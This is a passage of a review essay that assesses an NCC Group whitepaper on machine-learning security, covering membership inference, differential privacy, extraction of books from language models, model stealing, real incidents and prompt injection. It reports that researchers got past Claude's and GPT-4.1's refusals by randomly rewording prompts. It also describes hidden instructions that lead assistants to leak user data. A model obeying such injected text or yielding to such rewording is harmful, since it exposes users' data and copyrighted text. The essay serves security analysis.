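Strong membership attacks are hard to run on language models because the attacker has to train many similar models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to find out how well the attack could work.

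They measured how often the attack rated a random member above a random non-member, where guessing would score 50%. Under realistic training conditions the figure never reached 70%, and for the largest model it was only 55%. Repetition made models more vulnerable. Training one small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the figure from 62% to 74%.

Attacks that need much less compute often barely beat guessing in controlled tests. Some earlier studies had reported about 80% for such attacks, but their examples of text the model hadn't seen were written after its training, so an attack could score well just by telling new text from old.

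### What differential privacy protects

*Differential privacy*, the defence Anley lists for sensitive data, has an exact definition. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible resulting models:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Here ε and δ are small numbers that set the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one record can make a result at most about e^ε times as likely, with a tiny allowance δ. The usual method caps each example's influence at every training step and then adds random noise.

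Google used this method to train a language model with 1 billion parameters, described in *VaultGemma* (2025). Its ε is at most 2, so, ignoring δ, a membership attack can multiply the odds that a passage was in the training data by at most e², or about 7.4. If the chance was 1% beforehand, it can't rise above about 7%. Google's researchers tested about a million training samples and found no memorised text.

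The model is roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11% on a trivia test, against 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. Anley's warning that the guarantees are extremely narrow also still applies, because this one covers only a single sequence of 1,024 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), not a whole document or person. Some documents could appear in the training data up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, the limit weakens from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. That guarantees almost nothing, although the actual leak may be far smaller.

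Private training can also make a model's output less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles on the same topics. For topics in AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary training and 31.6% after private training with ε = 8. The figure for the original model, which had not been trained on the articles, was 32.9%. The private model made things up instead of leaving out what it had failed to learn.

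### Getting the text back

Language models sometimes repeat their training data word for word. In the attack Anley describes, the attacker generates many passages and ranks them by how likely they are to be copies, partly by comparing similar models' responses to them.

Researchers have since recovered nearly whole books from commercial models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. In their best runs, they recovered the following shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, almost word for word:

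| Model | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Gemini and Grok complied with the request, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two by randomly altering its wording, which took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. The results for Harry Potter aren't typical, and most of their experiments with eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers could also check the output against the books, whereas someone looking for an unknown medical record wouldn't know how it began or whether the model had made it up.

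False alarms are a problem here too. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models with some extra training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that it counted matches as short as five words, when the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The researchers had generated roughly 100 times as much text as the book contained, so some short matches were bound to occur by chance. Their prompts also included detailed summaries of the passages, which could give away some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words, are real. The dispute matters because people considering copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the 85–90% figure.

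Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well they could identify a passage as training data and how easily they could extract it, so a membership test can't replace an extraction test.

### Copying the model

*Model stealing* by queries means using a model's answers to build a copy of it. Anley distinguishes accurate copies from faithful ones, which also reproduce the original's mistakes. An accurate copy is enough for someone who wants a free substitute, but an attacker who wants to prepare adversarial images or extract training data needs a faithful one.

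Simple models are easy to copy exactly. If a model multiplies each of ten inputs by a weight, adds a constant and uses the logistic function to turn the total into a confidence score p, an attacker can recover the total by computing log(p / (1 − p)). Each query gives one equation with eleven unknowns (the ten weights and the constant), so eleven well-chosen queries reveal the whole model. Anley's reading list for beginners opens with a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on stealing models through their public interfaces. Neural networks are much harder to copy exactly, partly because their training starts from random numbers.

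Companies that want a competing product may not need an exact copy. *Distillation* means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, which produces something close to what Anley calls an approximate copy. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. OpenAI and other American developers have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models.

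## Does the paper's advice hold up, and who has used it?

Much of Anley's advice would suit any online service. For six of his nine classes of attack, he recommends limiting how quickly users can send queries, usually along with requiring them to log in. He also suggests alerts for unusual bursts of use. These measures slow attackers and help the owner trace them, but they can't stop a malicious model file or poisoned training data.

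A query limit works better against some attackers than others. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed a 2021 competition to fool machine learning systems that detect phishing pages (fake web pages that trick people into giving away passwords). Contestants altered ten pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with all 70 combinations of page and detector. The fourth-placed team, which probably automated its attack, sent 9,982 queries. The winners sent 320, or fewer than five per success. A limit strict enough to stop the fourth-placed team might not have affected the winners. But the winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky with expert knowledge of web pages, and they finished on the last of the competition's 42 days.

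### Ordinary flaws in machine learning systems

Anley gives a chapter to flaws unrelated to models, because NCC Group found them when it reviewed machine learning applications. One is leaving passwords or access keys in source code, where anyone with a copy of the code can use them, including former employees. Deleting a key from the latest version isn't enough, because version-control systems keep earlier versions. The owner has to change the key and should then keep the new one in a *credential vault*, a separate secure store that the program reads from when it runs.

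A cloud application can depend on thousands of outside packages, any of which may contain a mistake or malicious code. Machine learning libraries add to the risk because they read many complicated file types, such as images, video and compressed files. Anley advises using as few packages as possible, updating them regularly and getting them from vetted sources, though he warns that these sources may be slow to pass on fixes.

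The chapter also covers *SQL injection*, in which an attacker types part of a database command into an input such as a login form. This works when a program builds its commands by joining pieces of text, because the database can't distinguish the user's words from the programmer's. A *parameterised* query sends the command and the user's text separately, so the database treats the text only as data.

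The exposed notebook server is probably the easiest of these flaws to exploit. A *notebook* is a web page where a data scientist types a few lines of code, runs them and sees the result underneath. The code often runs on a central server, close to the company's data. If the server doesn't ask for a password, an attacker who can reach it can do the following:

1. Open the page, just as an employee would.
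2. Type in some code and run it.
3. Use that code to read or change whatever the server has access to, which may include training data, model files and the keys to other systems.

An attacker doesn't need to find a programming mistake in a notebook server, because the server is designed to run code. Anley says NCC Group regularly finds Jupyter, Zeppelin and similar servers with little or no protection. He advises requiring a login and, ideally, using notebooks only on the data scientist's own machine.

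Such a flaw can also defeat the defences around a model. A strict query limit doesn't help if an intruder can copy the model file, and Anley reports that companies fairly often leave these files in cloud storage with lax permissions. He thinks concentrating on the model can leave a team less time for the rest of the application. In The Daily Swig's *Take threats against machine learning systems seriously, security firm warns*, he added that developers often hold very powerful credentials and that their experiments need large volumes of data.

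### Do real attackers use these methods?

Anley told The Daily Swig that NCC Group had "successfully conducted simulated attacks on similar lines with customers". He conceded that attacks on privacy are less straightforward than stealing a database through SQL injection, but called them "certainly practical". He gave no figures and didn't describe the customers' systems. His account is evidence that skilled testers can carry out such attacks, but not that criminals do. Criminals might not bother, since SQL injection may get them the same data with less work.

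Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tricks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. Two reports matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning".

They also studied a commercial phishing detector that classifies pages by their appearance. In July 2022 its results were uncertain for 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to evade it. The most common tricks were changing the style of a company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had calculated these changes from a model's gradients, though they couldn't rule it out.

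However, they may have missed the most successful attacks because they looked only at pages the detector was unsure about. They would not have seen a phishing page that fooled the detector as thoroughly as Anley's altered image of a dog fooled his classifier.

Facebook's spam defences show why Anley's hill climbing would be hard to use on some live systems. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines a post's content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked the post, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The spammer also never sees the scores that hill climbing needs.

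### What the incidents show

Garraghan (2024), in *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations*, collected 23 reported vulnerabilities in AI systems in everyday use. The study was for the UK government, by the security company Mindgard. Garraghan puts the share that were actual incidents, rather than researchers' demonstrations and tests, at under 30%. But the study's appendix labels at least these seven as incidents, which is slightly more than 30% of 23:

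| Target | What happened | Closest match in Anley's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Twitter chatbot | Users taught it to produce hate speech | Data poisoning |
| Clearview AI, a face-recognition company | A misconfigured system exposed source code and credentials | Ordinary flaws |
| VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service | Someone submitted computer-generated samples that spoiled the data used to classify ransomware | Data poisoning |
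| A Chinese tax system | Fraudsters turned photos into videos that passed a face check, and stole $77 million | Adversarial perturbation |
| ID.me, an identity-checking service | A fraudster used forged driving licences to obtain at least $3.4 million in benefits | Adversarial perturbation |
| PyTorch | Attackers uploaded a malicious package under the name of a real one | Ordinary flaws |
| ChatGPT | Users could see the titles of other people's conversations | Ordinary flaws |

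The two fraud cases fit Anley's class only loosely because the fraudsters used fake videos and documents rather than small, calculated changes to an input. Garraghan classes the ChatGPT case as prompt injection, but the cited BBC report describes it as a bug.

None of the seven involved membership inference, model inversion or copying a model through its answers. These attacks could be happening unnoticed, because their queries can look like normal use. Garraghan also warns that companies may not report the attacks they find.

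There is even less evidence about defences. Only 7% of the reports in Garraghan's study compared ways of detecting or fixing the problem, and 40% gave no recommendation. The rest borrowed recommendations from academic work on similar models or offered them without evidence. These reports therefore don't show how well adversarial training or differential privacy works against real attackers.

The December 2022 attack on PyTorch is a useful test of Anley's advice on outside software. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, explain that the malicious package shared its name with one that PyTorch's nightly test version needed. Python's installer gave the public package index priority over PyTorch's own, so it fetched the attackers' package, which sent them usernames, files and other data from the victim's computer. Anley's advice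 to use checked sources could have prevented this. Cutting unnecessary packages wouldn't have helped, because PyTorch needed a package of that name, and frequent updating would have made infection more likely.

More recent evidence mostly concerns malicious models. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 were found on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that others found in early 2025 exploited the same weakness in pickle. They don't say whether these models harmed anyone. Even so, these discoveries and the ByteDance intern's sabotage make malicious models the best supported of Anley's nine classes. The accusations of distillation against DeepSeek suggest that model stealing matters too, at least between competitors.

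Smith and Ingram also say that hacking the systems around a model is often more practical than attacking the model mathematically, if the attacker has access. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent support.

### The missing class: prompt injection

Anley's paper came out nearly five months before ChatGPT, and none of its nine classes deals with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. For example, an attacker might use a web page to tell an AI assistant to send them its user's private data. Garraghan found that reports of prompt injection increased from 2022 onwards. Smith and Ingram describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, reported in 2025, that could leak data through the documents the assistant consulted.

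Anley defines adversarial perturbation as crafting an input to get a desired output, which is broad enough to include this. But the defences he lists for that class don't suit it well. Limiting queries doesn't help when one document is enough, nor does requiring a login when the victim is the person using the assistant.

Anley's account of SQL injection is closer to the problem of prompt injection, because both attacks work when a program mixes trusted instructions with untrusted text. Databases have parameterised queries to keep the two apart, but a language model reads everything as one stream of text and has no equally reliable way to separate them.

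NCC Group researcher Jose Selvi published *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* in December 2022. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024), his colleague David Brauchler advised designers to consider the model itself as a possible attacker.

The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, does include prompt injection. It separates predictive models, such as classifiers, from generative models, which produce text or images. For predictive models it lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, which together cover most of what Anley calls adversarial perturbation, data poisoning, training data extraction and model stealing. For generative models it adds supply-chain attacks, attacks through the user's own prompts, and indirect prompt injection through material from other sources. NIST also classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, which avoids mixing methods and goals as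 Anley's list does. A tester would still find more in Anley's paper about which libraries' model files can run code.

### Who has used the paper?

Virtualization Review's *Machine Learning Security Paper Unveils 'Uncomfortable Truths'* (2022) appeared two days after the paper was published, and InfoQ's *Machine Learning Systems Vulnerable to Specific Attacks* (2022) followed in August. Some of the trade press coverage made the experiments sound more realistic than they were. The Daily Swig wrote that NCC Group had recreated attacks on models "deployed in real-world applications", although the face-recognition lock was a crude demonstration and the hospital records were synthetic. The interviewer in Nextgov's *New Research Points to Hidden Vulnerabilities Within Machine Learning Systems* said that the paper detailed dozens of real-world attacks.

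Anley told Nextgov that organizations should hire outside security reviewers and show them the source code. NCC Group sells such reviews, so it has a financial interest in this advice, but access to the code would help reviewers find problems that a black-box test misses.

Citations are harder to find than press coverage. Only one of four later reviews of AI security cites the paper. That review is *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, for which Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues surveyed 415 documents for the UK government. They describe Anley's paper as "validated on experimental data", but found no experiments in most industry white papers. Their description is fair, although Anley doesn't give measurements for all of his experiments.

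Garraghan and Smith and Ingram don't list the paper in their references, and neither does a 2024 review by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, also for the UK government. Four reviews are too few to show how widely people have cited it.

Martinez del Rincon and colleagues separately list the evidence Anley gave to a House of Lords committee in 2023 on the security of large language models. The invitation shows that the committee wanted his expertise, but not that it relied on this paper.

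Similar advice in other guides isn't evidence that the whitepaper influenced them. Garraghan, for instance, recommends query limits but credits them to other sources, including Microsoft and the US research organisation MITRE. Garraghan also found that many recommendations in this field come from a few sources, some of which cite each other, so agreement between guides is weaker support for the advice than it seems.
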